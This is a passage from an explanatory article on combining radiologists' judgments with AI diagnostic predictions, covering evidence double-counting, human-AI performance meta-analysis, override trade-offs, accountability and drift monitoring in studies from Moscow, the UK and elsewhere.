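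Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. A radiologist estimates a 20% chance for one patient, then sees that the AI's estimate is 40%. Compared with the 15% base rate, the AI's estimate looks like evidence for an opacity and seems to multiply the odds by 3.8. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would move to about 29%. But the radiologist has already taken account of most of the information behind the AI's estimate. If the AI's estimate is usually above 40% for patients who have an opacity and whom radiologists put at 20%, then 40% is weak evidence against an opacity, and the right answer is a little below 20%. In the data, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them.

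Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting by itself can't make decisions worse, because a radiologist who adjusts too little still adjusts in the right direction. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap. The multiplication rule also ignores overlap within each class, so it could lead to the same kind of mistake.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) show in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, that the problem extends far beyond radiology. They analyzed 370 comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Overall, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis is evidence about AI advice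 and provides little evidence about software that combines their predictions.

When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% on photographs of birds and from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews, where they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

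Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Because AI has improved substantially since 2023, more tasks now fall into the group where having a person make the final decision lowered accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a compromise that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the team, has since proposed. The AI would read the cases where it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

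### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

If radiologists move towards the AI's answer before recording their own, a fusion formula counts the AI's evidence twice, because it treats their agreement as separate confirmation. For this reason, the Moscow study can't be used to fit such a formula.

The workflow that Leibig and colleagues propose has the right order for fusion, because the radiologist scores the mammogram before seeing any warning from the software. The software shows its warning only if the radiologist scored the mammogram as not suspicious. For fusion, the system would have to store that first score and use it even if the radiologist later changes it.

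Clinicians may also change how they report once they know a formula will use their answers. A radiologist who thinks the formula gives her too little weight could say 95% when she means 80%. Agarwal and colleagues mention such strategic answers but leave them for later research. A hospital could check for them by comparing its radiologists' calibration before and after it adopts the formula.

### When the formula overrules the clinician

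A formula can overrule a clinician by clearing a scan the clinician flagged or by flagging one the clinician cleared. In the Moscow data, clearing the 49 scans on which only the radiologist reported a haemorrhage would have removed 4 false alarms but missed 45 real haemorrhages. Flagging the 305 scans on which only the AI reported one would have found 12 more haemorrhages but raised 293 false alarms. A hospital should treat the two kinds of override differently, because a missed haemorrhage sends a bleeding patient home, while a second look at the scan can correct a false alarm.

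Khoruzhaya and colleagues therefore recommend that a radiologist check every positive AI result, possibly at the end of the shift, so that alarms don't interrupt other work. The delay is a drawback for haemorrhages, because most of their growth happens within the first 6 to 24 hours. A hospital could shorten the delay by checking the cases with the highest joint probability first.

Another test can also settle a disagreement between clinician and AI. In the hip study, 116 of the patients with a fracture also had a CT scan. The radiologist's X-ray report had been doubtful or negative for 31 of them, and the AI had flagged 30 of those. Salzmann and colleagues argue that these 30 scans mainly confirmed what the AI had found and might have been unnecessary. The figures could equally support keeping the scan when the radiologist and the AI disagree, since a CT scan is a minor burden compared with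 the unnecessary operation it could prevent.

### Who answers for the result

In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, no radiologist looks at the examinations the AI clears, so responsibility for a missed cancer would have to fall on whoever supplies or runs the system. In their proposed product, a radiologist approves every report. They write that the algorithm can't directly be held accountable when a radiologist rejects a correct prediction, but that its provider should have to train users and monitor what happens to the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than act alone.

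If the clinician has to sign a fusion formula's joint answer when it differs from her own, she is responsible for a diagnosis she disagrees with. If she may change it, the joint answer is just more advice, and she may underweight it or count its evidence twice. The formula's measured accuracy then no longer applies to the diagnoses patients receive, so a trial would have to measure both the formula's answers and the signed diagnoses.

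Fear of being blamed could also affect how doctors use AI. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists only raise their estimates after seeing the AI's prediction, as they might if they were afraid to rule anything out. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, so this fear can't explain the results by itself.

### Noticing when the model or the reader changes

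A formula goes out of date when the clinician or the AI changes. In Moscow, experts checked 80 random scans a month for each AI service. About a third of the scans showed a haemorrhage, or about 26 a month. If an AI's sensitivity fell from 96% to 90%, the experts would need about 110 scans with haemorrhages to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which would take more than four months.

Tracking how often the radiologist and the AI disagree can give an earlier warning, because it needs no expert and uses every scan. In the Moscow sample, they disagreed on 10.4% of scans. A sudden change in that rate would show that the AI, the readers or the patients had changed, and experts could then check a sample of the disagreements to find out which. Tracking disagreement would not reveal a decline if the AI and the readers began to miss the same cases.

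One of the Moscow services raised fewer false alarms the longer it was in use, so a formula fitted to its early results would give its later positive findings too little weight.

Moving a model to another hospital can immediately change its performance. Zheng and colleagues' liver model had an adapted AUC of 0.90, which fell to between 0.73 and 0.81 at three outside hospitals. A method that adjusts the network to new images without any diagnoses raised it to between 0.81 and 0.85. Dvijotham and colleagues moved their AI unchanged to a new US site and refitted only the deferral rule. The AI was less accurate there, so the refitted rule sent more cases to clinicians. As few as 40 local cases were enough for the combination to outperform both the AI and the clinicians.

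New readers were less of a problem in the UK test of CoDoC, which improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions were not in its training data. CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so unlike a confusion matrix, it doesn't depend on how a particular reader errs.
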